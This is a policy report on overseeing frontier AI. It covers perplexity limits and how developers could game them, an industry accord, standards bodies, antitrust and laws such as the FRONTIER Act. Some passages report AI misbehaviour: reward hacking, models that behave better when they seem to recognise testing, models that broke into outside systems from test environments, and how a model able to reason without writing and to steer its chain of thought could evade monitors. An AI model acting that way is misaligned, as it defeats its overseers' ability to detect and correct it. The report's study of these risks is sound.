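| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August 2026 | 0.238 | 175.8 |
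| Claude Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.225 | 186.3 |

A limit of 0.89 on OpenAI's scale would have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, which was more capable. Anthropic's August model also had a better log-perplexity than Opus 5.5 but a lower AECI. Over longer periods the two measures move together, so this is a much stronger objection to a precise limit than to using perplexity to follow the general trend. The scores in the table are also not comparable between companies. Comparing them directly would suggest that Fable 5.2 predicts text three times as well as Astra, which it does not.

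In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimated how much progress would continue under a limit on perplexity. He took 19 open reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 and measured their perplexity with a method that does not depend on how each company divides text. Among models with the same perplexity, the ECI rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 for the best open models overall. A limit could therefore at most halve the speed of progress, if closed models behave the same way. Ivanov is unsure that they do, and developers under a limit would put more effort into improvements it did not cover. His results were similar for code and other text, which is some evidence against Ord's concern about code.

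Kaplan's second objection is that a developer could easily make its model's perplexity look worse. It could change how training slows down towards the end, add a second training goal, or test the model on text in an unfamiliar format. These changes wouldn't necessarily harm the product, and customers don't pay for low perplexity. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never writes the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity but could be extremely capable. Kaplan argues that to lower its score on a capability index, a company would have to make its product worse or lie about it. He may be too confident, because a company could also test its model with poor tools or too little time to reason. But it would have to hide that from evaluators, whereas it could defend an unusual training method as a legitimate choice.

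The third objection is that developers who can't improve pre-training will use smaller base models and much more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more dangerous. Anthropic trains its models in thousands of simulated tasks, and a badly designed reward in even one of them can teach a model to pursue high scores by unwanted means. In Anthropic's automated tests, misbehaviour scores fell as the base model became stronger, from 3.19 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 3.10 for Sonnet 5.5, 2.79 for Opus 5.5 and 2.67 for Fable 5.2.

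Four models from one company are weak evidence, and Kaplan calls the finding preliminary. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely of the four to recognise that it was being tested, which may be why it behaved better. But the argument about incentives doesn't depend on these scores. If a law restricts one route to greater capability, developers will take another, so legislators should check that the alternative is not worse.

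Kaplan would keep perplexity as an early warning and add a capability index, tests of whether models can evade monitoring, and measures of how much AI speeds up AI research and how involved humans remain. Embedded evaluators would test internal models. The proposal is more complete than OpenAI's suggestion, but it gives regulators several measures that may conflict and does not reduce them to a single limit.

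### Choosing between the measures

| | Training compute | Capability tests | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a regulator know it before training? | Yes, from the developer's plan | No, although tests can start on unfinished versions | Only as a forecast; the actual score comes before reinforcement learning |
| Is it comparable between companies? | Yes, if they count the same stages | Only with the same tests, tools and time | Only with the same text and units |
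| How could a developer game it? | Use distillation, or divide a project into several runs | Submit a weaker version, or test it badly | Change the training method or submit an unfinished base model |
| How could an outsider check it? | Compare chip records, electricity and training logs | Run the tests independently on the model in use | Run the base model on secret text and trace it to the finished model |

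A developer facing a limit wants its model to look weak on the test. On ordinary benchmarks, companies have an incentive to look good, and the main worry is that the model has already seen the answers. Keeping the test text secret would prevent that, but a developer could still submit an unfinished version of the model. Evaluators would have to see the versions saved during training and confirm which one became the product.

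A regulator could combine the measures, since each is most useful at a different time. Planned compute and the developer's spending would determine who has to notify the regulator before training. If perplexity then fell below an agreed level, the developer would have to stop and allow more testing before starting reinforcement learning. Capability tests would determine whether anyone could use the finished model, and would be repeated after large updates. A developer could still manipulate any of these measures, but manipulating perplexity would only help it avoid the testing before reinforcement learning. Combining the measures would mean more work for inspectors and a rule that is harder to explain to the public than a single number.

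### A limit based on monitoring

Altman and Brockman call perplexity the "closest approximation of model IQ", according to Constantin, but they would base the first limit on whether people can still monitor the models. A model's intelligence would then matter mainly relative to the tools for supervising it.

Today's monitoring relies heavily on the chain of thought. Another AI system reads the model's written reasoning and alerts staff if the model plans something forbidden. This works only if the model has to write down the important steps. According to 机器之心's report on Kaplan's essay, OpenAI has found that models can do more tasks without written reasoning as their perplexity falls. The company also reported that Astra's chains of thought had become somewhat harder to read. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 was better than earlier models at controlling its chain of thought on request. A model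 that can both work without written reasoning and control what it writes could plan something harmful without leaving any sign for the monitor to find.

Developers could measure the hardest tasks that each model completes without written reasoning, and find the log-perplexity at which those tasks start to include dangerous ones. They would promise not to go below that value until they had better tools, such as a successor to the chain-of-thought monitors. Stanciuc reports that such a successor is one of Pachocki's conditions.

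Kaplan argues that better pre-training also improves monitoring, because developers can use stronger models as monitors. To test whether the monitors are keeping up, evaluators could instruct a model to carry out a hidden task during ordinary work and count how often the monitor notices. They would need many different tasks and a very high detection rate. If a monitor misses 1% of attempts and a company's agents make 10,000 attempts a month, 100 go unnoticed.

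Such a test would measure the danger more directly than perplexity does, but it would make it harder to agree on a common limit. Two developers could have equally capable models and very different monitors, so a single perplexity limit would be too strict for one or too loose for the other. If each developer's limit depended on its own monitors, someone would have to judge those monitors, and a company that wanted to move faster would have a strong incentive to choose an easy test.

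## Oversight led by the industry: accords and standards bodies

Whichever measure a rule uses, someone has to run the tests and decide whether a company has passed. The Trump administration has so far left most of that work to the companies. In September 2026, six of them signed a voluntary accord at the White House under which each would supervise itself. Three of the six, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have also discussed a shared standards body that would test models before release. Such a body would need government backing to have real power.

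### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of the six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. It takes its name from the term Trump now prefers for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic, Musk for xAI and Brockman for OpenAI. The other three were the chief executives of Nvidia, Meta and Google: Jensen Huang, Mark Zuckerberg and Sundar Pichai. The text, which webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) quotes at length, fills about a page and asks each company for four layers of control:

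1. The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment. This covers cybersecurity, biological and chemical threats. The company also makes sure that its models do not hack into other systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
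4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these people and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The accord covers training as well as release, so in principle it applies to internal models that a rule covering only release would miss. The clause about hacking responds to recent incidents. Anthropic had reported four cases of its models entering other organisations' systems from test environments, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed similar cases (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*).

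The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards, and accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". But the accord has no penalty, deadline or enforcer. Each company chooses its own auditor. If the board committee ignored an auditor's finding that the controls had failed, the company would have broken its word, but outsiders might never find out. A company that falsely told the public it was following the accord might break consumer protection law, though a prosecutor would struggle to prove a breach of terms this general.

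Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said the companies should police themselves. Robles (2026) reported in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration for preferring to work with AI companies instead of regulating them. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Amodei, one of the signatories, told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Trump's adviser David Sacks described it as the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety.

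### What FINRA does, and how much of it the AI plans copy

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind modelled his standards body on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private nonprofit organisation that oversees more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. FINRA's members fund it, mostly through fees based on their revenue, staff and trading. It writes rules, examines firms, and can demand documents and testimony. It can also fine, suspend or expel firms. In 2021 it fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million, its largest fine at the time, and ordered the company to pay customers about $12.6 million.

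FINRA's force comes from the government in two ways. Federal law requires almost every firm that trades securities with the public to join, so expulsion ends a broker's business. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, also approves FINRA's rules and hears appeals against its decisions. In 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that FINRA probably could not expel Alpine Securities before the SEC had a chance to review the case, because the Constitution limits the power that a private body may exercise on the government's behalf. A private AI body that could block a model on its own authority might face the same challenge.

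Hassabis's plan includes some of these features. The talks among the three companies have produced less detail. Citing CNN, Rubio-Licht (2026) reports in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* that Hassabis's July essay prompted the talks and that they began before the alarm over AI safety in September. In the table, a dash marks a point that public accounts leave open.

| | FINRA | Hassabis's plan | Talks among the three companies |
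|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays? | Member firms | The industry | — |
| Who supervises it? | The SEC | The US government | — |
| Must firms join? | Yes, by federal law | — | — |
| How does it check? | Examinations, documents and testimony | Tests before release | Tests before release |
| What can it do to a firm? | Fine, suspend or expel it | Slow the whole industry; fines — | — |

An AI body would also have far fewer members than FINRA, which can lose any one of them without much effect on its budget. If six developers shared an AI body's costs equally, each would supply about 17% of its income. Unless membership were compulsory, a developer that disliked a finding could threaten to leave.

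### What the companies could do better than a government

Most of the people who understand frontier models best work for the companies that build them, and governments find it hard to hire them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) mentions advertisements for entry-level jobs at Anthropic at around $400,000 a year. At that salary, the $10 million budget of the American government's testing centre would pay 25 people and leave nothing for computing power. Larkfield, the hypothetical developer that spends $5 billion a year on AI, could match that budget with 0.2% of its spending.

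Companies can also act quickly. They signed the accord 17 days after Amodei's essay on pacing the frontier, and two months later he was still proposing principles for a law. Speed would matter even more once a body had begun work, because tests of dangerous abilities can become useless within months. A committee of engineers could replace them faster than a legislature could.

A third advantage is that a company may show its internal models and mistakes to a body that cannot fine it, while hiding them from a regulator that can. Early in 2026, four developers gave METR access to their internal models, which no law required. But a company that gives access voluntarily can also withdraw it.

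Industry agreements can also cross borders without a treaty or parliamentary ratification. Companies from the United States, China, South Korea, France and the United Arab Emirates all signed the safety commitments made in Seoul in 2024. Musk has suggested that rivals test one another's models before release, naming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and "three or four of the leading Chinese companies". Competitors would have the skill and incentive to find faults. But they would also learn a lot about one another's products and might exaggerate a danger to delay a rival, so a neutral laboratory would probably do the job better.

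In the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), a group of governments wrote that no state, company or international organisation could manage all the risks of frontier AI alone. This is a reason to involve companies in oversight, but it hardly supports leaving them in charge.

### The objections, and some replies

Karpf, a political scientist, thinks Amodei's concern about AI is genuine but comes second to his commercial ambitions. Basu cites a leaked prospectus in which Anthropic described a path to a value above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was seeking at least $30 billion from investors. A standards body that held back a flagship model for a month would cost its own funders a great deal of money.

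Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved the books of the energy company Enron before Enron collapsed in 2001. Amodei had pointed to banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf answers that those supervisors are there because the law requires it, and that monitoring fails without the threat of heavy fines.

The American nuclear industry has regulated itself more successfully. Its operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, because they realised that a disaster at one plant could turn the public against all of them. The institute inspects and grades each plant, and its grades affect what the operator pays for insurance. AI developers have a similar shared interest, since an attack by one company's agents leads to calls to regulate the rest. But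 they compete for the same customers much more directly than nuclear plants did, and a government regulator has always been able to shut a nuclear plant that ignored the institute's advice.

Another worry is that members will adopt their existing practices as the standard. A company has little reason to vote for a rule that it would fail. Karpf complains that Amodei wants the government to require everyone to do the testing that Anthropic has already adopted. The first pledges that companies made to the White House, in July 2023, applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market.

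Weak standards can still be useful if legislators later build on them. The companies that signed the Seoul commitments promised to publish safety frameworks, and California's SB 53 and the European Union's code of practice now rely on documents of this kind. The law thus requires companies to produce documents in a format the industry developed. This is the most persuasive argument for an accord, but it depends on governments following up with legislation.

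An accord also can't bind a company that doesn't join it. No Chinese developer signed the White House accord, and neither did Amazon or Microsoft, although both had made the 2023 pledges. Nvidia did sign, and in theory it could refuse to sell chips to developers that rejected the standards. But that isn't part of the accord, and an agreement among the signatories to cut off a competitor's chip supply could be illegal. A law that made membership compulsory would solve the problem only in the country that passed it.

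The last difficulty is that people may not believe the results. Karpf observes that readers who think Amodei is responsible see his essay as leadership, while those who distrust him see it as salesmanship. A certificate from a body partly funded by Anthropic would divide people in the same way. The public would have good reason to believe such a body when it declared a model dangerous, because that finding would hurt its funders, but much less reason to believe it when it declared a model safe, which is the finding the companies would most often want.

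Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology told Rubio-Licht that outside evaluators need agreed measurements, a way to report failures to people outside the company, and rules that make companies fix the problems evaluators find. The White House accord includes a promise to fix problems but no outside channel for reporting them.

### How well companies kept earlier promises

In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies made eight pledges to the White House, including on outside testing, security and public reporting. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, turned the pledges into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately scored every company on every question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 75.6% of the time and settled the rest with their colleagues.

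The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed about a year later than the others, scored 13%. Companies did best, averaging 92%, on the pledge to mark AI-made images and audio so people can trace their origin, but many passed only because they made no models that generate images or audio. All sixteen described what their models could do, which also helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic met the test for sharing non-public information with the government.

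The companies did worst on protecting model weights from theft, and eleven of them scored zero. The paper gives the average for this pledge as 17% in one place and 22.9% in another, and the individual scores fit the lower figure. A zero meant that the researchers found no public evidence, not necessarily that security was poor, and a company may have good reasons to keep its defences secret. The companies had never promised to publish most of this information, so the study cannot distinguish pledges they broke from pledges they kept without disclosing it. The scores may also overstate the effect of the pledges, since companies earned credit for things they might have done anyway.

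Members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for AI safety, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the rest. The forum publishes guidance that may have helped its members. But the members were also some of the largest developers and had more staff to write reports, so the gap is only weak evidence that industry bodies improve behaviour.

Twenty companies eventually signed the Seoul commitments, each promising to publish a safety framework. In *Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Stelling and colleagues at the nonprofit SaferAI assessed the twelve published frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other dangerous industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would still have scored only 52%. Almost none of the frameworks specified the capability level at which the company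 would pause development, although the signatories had promised something close to this in Seoul.

These scores measure the quality of the documents, and a company with a poor document may behave well. They also depend on the researchers' criteria, which are stricter than the commitments. But if a framework leaves out the stopping point, outsiders cannot show that the company has passed it.

No body had the authority to settle a 2025 dispute over whether Google had broken the commitments it made in Seoul. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March and published its first safety report on the model some weeks later. In August, 60 British politicians signed a letter accusing the company of breaking its commitments. Google replied that it was keeping them, and the dispute went no further.

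### When Boeing certified its own aircraft

Aviation has a longer record, and a worse failure. For decades, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has let manufacturers' employees do some safety checks on its behalf. The reasons resemble those for an industry-led AI body. Boeing's engineers know its aircraft best, and the head of the FAA told the Senate in 2019 that the agency would need about 10,000 more staff and another $1.8 billion to do all the work itself.

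Boeing's 737 MAX included software that could push the plane's nose down because of a single faulty sensor. Two of the planes crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people. The House transportation committee found that a Boeing test pilot in a simulator had once taken more than ten seconds to respond when the software switched on unexpectedly, and had judged the result catastrophic. Some of the Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA knew about that test but did not tell the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey, 39% of the representatives who responded said they had perceived potential undue pressure.

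The experts were knowledgeable, but they failed to protect passengers because their careers depended on the company. Congress kept delegation, but in 2020 it passed a law that gave the FAA the power to approve the individual employees who act on its behalf and introduced penalties for managers who interfere with them. An AI standards body could adopt both rules.

One case cannot show how often delegation fails, and flying remained very safe overall under the same system. The committee also criticised FAA managers for overruling their own specialists in Boeing's favour, so government supervisors can make the same mistakes. Still, the FAA could refuse to certify a plane and later grounded the whole fleet, while the White House accord gives nobody comparable power over a model.

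### When rivals agree to slow down

Self-regulation meant to slow development could also violate antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may delay its own products for any reason, so Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model for AI research is lawful. But if Anthropic, Google and OpenAI promised one another to wait, a court might treat the promise as an agreement to restrict output, which antitrust law is meant to prevent.

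An agreement between competitors can violate antitrust law even if it is meant to improve safety. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered American engineers' rule against competing on price. The engineers argued that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court held that an industry could not defend an agreement by claiming that competition itself was dangerous. AI developers would be making a similar argument if they defended an agreement by saying that racing makes AI unsafe.

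On 18 September four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company, accusing them of illegally agreeing to slow down. The plaintiffs say a slowdown would make their subscriptions less valuable. Huamani (2026) explains in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the case relies largely on public statements. Amodei published his essay on 12 September, and the other companies' leaders responded favourably the same day.

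The plaintiffs will have to show that the companies committed themselves to a common plan, and praising a rival's essay is not enough to prove that. But the executives' statements may count against the companies. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that Amodei had written that coordinating on the pace of development would need an antitrust waiver, and that Altman had said OpenAI would not wait for one. OpenAI's November proposal that developers agree on limits to their models' intelligence raises the same antitrust problem.

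Other kinds of cooperation carry less risk. Companies can usually share test methods or warn one another about security flaws, because neither stops them from competing. Evan Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that developers have more room for joint safety work than the talk of waivers suggests. The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, held a debate in *AI & Antitrust* (2026) that focused on the harder case, in which competitors decide that safety requires them to slow or coordinate the release of new capabilities.

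AI developers have asked for more protection from antitrust law, without much success. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson said that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want such exemptions while lobbying for new rules, as Godoy reported in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* (2026). He was giving a personal opinion, but his agency is one of the two that enforce federal antitrust law.

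Government action could reduce the legal risk in several ways, some much more effective than others.

- **Informal approval** does very little. The Supreme Court ruled in 1940 that oil companies gained no immunity from the fact that officials had known of their scheme and tolerated it. Trump's signature on the accord would not protect a later agreement to slow down.
- **A letter from the Justice Department** can say that it does not intend to challenge a particular plan. Private plaintiffs, such as the four subscribers, could still sue.
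- **The Defense Production Act** lets the president sponsor voluntary agreements among competitors for national defence, and gives companies that follow them a defence against antitrust claims. The government used it during the Covid pandemic to let medical suppliers coordinate. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive agreement would work, and opponents would probably dispute whether slowing AI counts as defence.
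- **An exemption passed by Congress** could protect agreements on a short list of subjects, such as waiting periods, while leaving prices and customers out.
- **A legal limit** would make the agreement unnecessary. If Congress set the waiting period, each developer would simply be obeying the law.

Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) reports that the subscribers do not oppose companies asking Congress or the White House for regulation. American law generally protects joint lobbying.

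A standards body could also gain antitrust protection if Congress created it and a federal agency supervised it closely. In 1975 the Supreme Court held that the New York Stock Exchange could fix its members' commissions, which would normally be illegal, because the SEC had the power to review them. A private association of AI developers would not have this defence. An American exemption would not bind competition authorities in Europe or elsewhere, so companies that wanted an international slowdown would still need the consent of several governments.

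## Oversight led by the state: laws, public testing institutes and the power to block a model

Unlike an industry body, which binds only the companies that join it, a law binds every developer that does business in the place that passed it. California and New York require developers to disclose how they manage severe risks, and the European Union can fine them for neglecting those risks. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would add compulsory audits. Amodei wants to go further and let an agency halt a training run.

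| | What officials can demand | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | A published safety framework, model reports and incident reports | At release, after an incident, and every three months for internal use | In force |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Much the same | Much the same, with faster incident reports | Starts on 1 January 2027 |
| AI Act (EU) | Risk assessments, documents and access to the model | Once the model is on the EU market | In force, with fines possible since August |
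| FRONTIER Act (US bill) | Audits, continuing assessment, and suspension in an emergency | During development, internal use and release | Not passed |
| Amodei's November outline | Licensed tests, embedded evaluators, and a halt to release or training | From the start of training | No bill text |

### Disclosure in California and New York

SB 53 applies to any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, but its main duties fall on companies with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. A developer has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger. The state attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation.

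New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also creates an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator. Illinois passed a related law, SB 315, in 2026.

Officials can use these laws against a company that hides an incident or breaks its own rules, but not against one whose rules are too weak. Suppose Larkfield, the hypothetical developer from earlier sections, decided that a model was safe unless it could design a complete biological weapon without human help. Larkfield could publish that standard, follow it and comply with the law, even if the model gave a trained biologist a lot of help designing one.

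### Fines in Europe

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will. The developer must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the weights. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026.

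The Commission can demand documents. If those are not enough, it can test the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can ask for the source code. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $10 billion in sales could be fined up to $300 million.

The Commission can also order a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. Amodei asked for a similar American power in June. The Commission's power applies to models on the European market, so it would probably not cover a model that a company uses only in its own offices in California. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so it is too early to know how readily it will use them.

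### Audits under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act with four colleagues in July 2026. The bill sorts companies into three tiers, and those in the higher tiers must also meet the duties of the tiers below.

- Frontier developers have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. They would publish a report with each new model and report critical incidents within 72 hours.
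- Large frontier developers have also earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. They would register with the Commerce Department, publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year.
- Very large frontier developers have earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion over three years. They would also hire a verifier licensed by the department, which would report at least every six months.

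The auditor and the verifier would do different jobs. If Larkfield's framework required only a multiple-choice test in biology, an auditor would check that Larkfield had run the test, while a verifier would have to decide whether the test was good enough. Both could see unredacted records and question staff. The verifier would cover internal use as well as release, and would send its report to the government and the company at the same time, so the company could not soften the findings before the government saw them.

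The FRONTIER Act would also count stolen weights or a loss of control as an incident even if nobody is hurt, whereas California requires an injury. The difference matters for cases like July's attack on Hugging Face, which harmed computers rather than people.

Some of the bill's other terms are weak. A developer could be fined up to $1 million a day for each violation, such as withholding records or missing a report, but the bill contains no clear penalty for ignoring the verifier's advice. Larkfield spends about $13.7 million a day on AI, so the maximum fine for one violation would add about 7% to that spending. A court order to comply would probably be a stronger deterrent.

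The verifier also has to judge whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had a one in 1,000 chance of causing a million deaths, its expected death toll would be 1,000. A verifier who expected it to save 2,000 lives through better medicine could approve it, while one who expected it to save 500 could not, and neither would have much evidence for their estimate.

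The developer would choose and pay its auditor, but payment could not depend on the result and neither could have a financial interest in the other. Germer (2026), in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, argues that oversight begins too late without records made at the time and truly independent verification. Anthropic (2026) suggests in its Advanced AI Framework that a government could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, which would make it harder for a company to choose a lenient one.

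Industry critics, by contrast, think the rules are too strict. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes an objection to an earlier draft's "aggressive auditing regime" and its data-sharing rules. The sponsors nevertheless shortened the deadline for reporting most incidents, which was 15 days in a draft summarised by the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan.

OpenAI supports parts of the bill. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* reported in September that this was the first time the company had backed a federal requirement for outside audits. Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, announced its support at a meeting with legislators.

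The bill has moved slowly. As of 9 September, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed no action since the House had referred it to two committees on 23 July. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that one sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, wanted a committee to take up the bill in September and add rules on containing models. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found in mid-September that none of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor.

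On 29 September, the day six companies signed the White House accord, opponents in the Senate blocked a bill that would have made review of frontier models mandatory. Both bills will lapse in early January unless the present Congress passes them first. Democrats will then control both houses. Parekh (2026) writes in *AI* that Senate Democrats are preparing a comprehensive AI bill. They would still need President Trump's signature or enough votes to override his veto.

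### Stopping a model

On 12 June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from using its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models. Amazon had warned officials about a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards, that could expose Fable's hacking ability. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* (2026) reported that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down. Anthropic disabled both models for all users.

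The government did not publish the order or its legal basis. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that officials most likely used a 2018 export control law. The law lets the Commerce Department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activities that may involve weapons of mass destruction. The department has often used such letters to block chip sales to China, but had never issued one this broad for an AI model. Anthropic said the flaw was minor and that other companies' models shared it.

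The restrictions lasted 18 days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had spent that time making sure Fable had "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). The episode showed that a government can act within hours, but neither the public nor Anthropic's competitors learned what standard a model had to meet.

The FRONTIER Act would replace this kind of improvisation with a procedure. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A risk is catastrophic if the model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

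An initial order could last up to 45 days. The developer could ask for a hearing, and the government would have to justify the order and show its evidence. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a new written finding. Breaking an order could cost $10 million a day, and a person who did so wilfully could face ten years in prison. The order would also cover modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its answers, but it could do little about copies of the weights that others had already downloaded.

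The procedure still leaves the Secretary a lot of discretion. The bill creates an under secretary for AI security, but the Secretary could reject that official's advice. The Secretary, or someone the Secretary appointed, would conduct the hearing. Courts could not review an initial order until a final one replaced it, except on constitutional grounds.

The bill would forbid officials to restrict a frontier model in any other way because of an imminent catastrophic risk, but they could try to avoid this limit by giving a different reason. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reported that Lutnick referred to "diversion risks" when he withdrew the June order. That phrase sounds more like ordinary export control than protection against a catastrophe.

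A larger problem is that the emergency power would apply only to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Anthropic notes in its framework that dangerous models may need less computing power over time, so more of them could fall below the threshold. The department could raise the threshold but not lower it, and states could not make up for this, because the bill would bar them from adding their own rules on catastrophic-risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets of that clause. Congress could correct the threshold problem by changing a few words to let the department lower it too.

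Anthropic's framework offers several ways to limit an agency's power to block a model. The agency might be allowed to act only on a short list of failures, such as a missing evaluation, an evaluator who lacked time or access, or an evaluator's finding that a model posed a significant risk. It might also have to sue the company and persuade a judge. These limits would make political abuse harder, but an agency that spotted a danger the evaluator had missed might have to wait to act on it.

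Amodei's November outline would let the government stop a training run before any emergency arose. Parekh describes the result as close to a licence to train. Amodei had considered limiting the computing power that companies use for capabilities research, but he now prefers to block models that reach a given level of ability without matching safeguards. A developer could then continue by improving its safety work, but the agency would have to judge what a half-trained model will be able to do, which is difficult with today's tests.

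Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member who heads a research centre at Georgetown University, would rely less on approval before release. She told Axios that commercial pressure could easily lead companies to rush tests before release, and suggested assessing the most capable models inside each company every quarter. The FRONTIER Act's regular reports are six months apart, which is long enough for a developer that finished a model every 120 days to train one, use it internally and replace it between two reports.

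### British and American testers

Officials with the power to block a model need staff who can judge when to use that power. Britain's AI Security Institute had more than 100 technical staff in 2025. Its counterpart in the US Commerce Department has about one-eighth of the budget and could not afford a team of that size.

Neither body can compel a company to submit a model. The British Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful models before it won the 2024 election, but the institute still depends on companies to grant access voluntarily. It lost that access for 17 days in September.

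The American centre has more influence than one would expect from its budget. It belongs to the same department that issued the June order, so a developer might hesitate to refuse it access to a model. But Lutnick created the centre in its present form without an act of Congress, and a later secretary could close it without one too.

A capable American testing institute would not need a huge staff. If five companies each released three models a year, and each test took six people two months, testing would take 15 full-time staff. Writing new tests and examining internal models would add much more work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) notes that, with roughly five frontier laboratories, a government-run assessment could be faster than building a private market of assessors from scratch. Funding would still be a problem under the FRONTIER Act, because its fees would pay for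 registering developers but not for licensing verifiers or reading their reports.

### What a law adds

The best argument for a law is that careful companies would no longer lose business to careless ones. If Congress required every developer to run the same tests, none could gain a few weeks by skipping them.

A law can also guarantee access that companies now grant voluntarily. Under the FRONTIER Act, a company could still hide trade secrets from the public, as Anthropic did with METR's October assessment, but officials could read the full version and challenge excessive redactions.

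Elected governments also have a better claim to decide what risks the public should bear. Connor Leahy of the campaign group ControlAI told Axios that in every sport "you have to separate the referee from the team players". Voters can remove a government that blocks too many models or too few, and courts can overturn its decisions. That argument is weaker for secret orders like the one in June, because voters and judges can't correct a decision if they never see the reasons for it.

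### Where state control could go wrong

Rules take a long time to come into force. If Congress passed the FRONTIER Act by 1 March 2027, the department would have until late August to write its main regulations, and the first yearly audits would be due in March 2028. The largest developers would have to hire a verifier within a year of the department licensing the first one with room for a client. If it did so in December 2027, their deadline would be December 2028. At the rate METR measured in November, the length of task that models can complete would double almost six times between March 2027 and December 2028. The emergency power has no such delay, so it would be available before most of the expertise needed to use it well.

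Regulators may also know too little to set good rules. Amodei acknowledged in June that they often lack the information to weigh complicated trade-offs, which can make regulation burdensome and ineffective. Hiring more testers would help, but officials would still depend on companies to explain how the newest models work.

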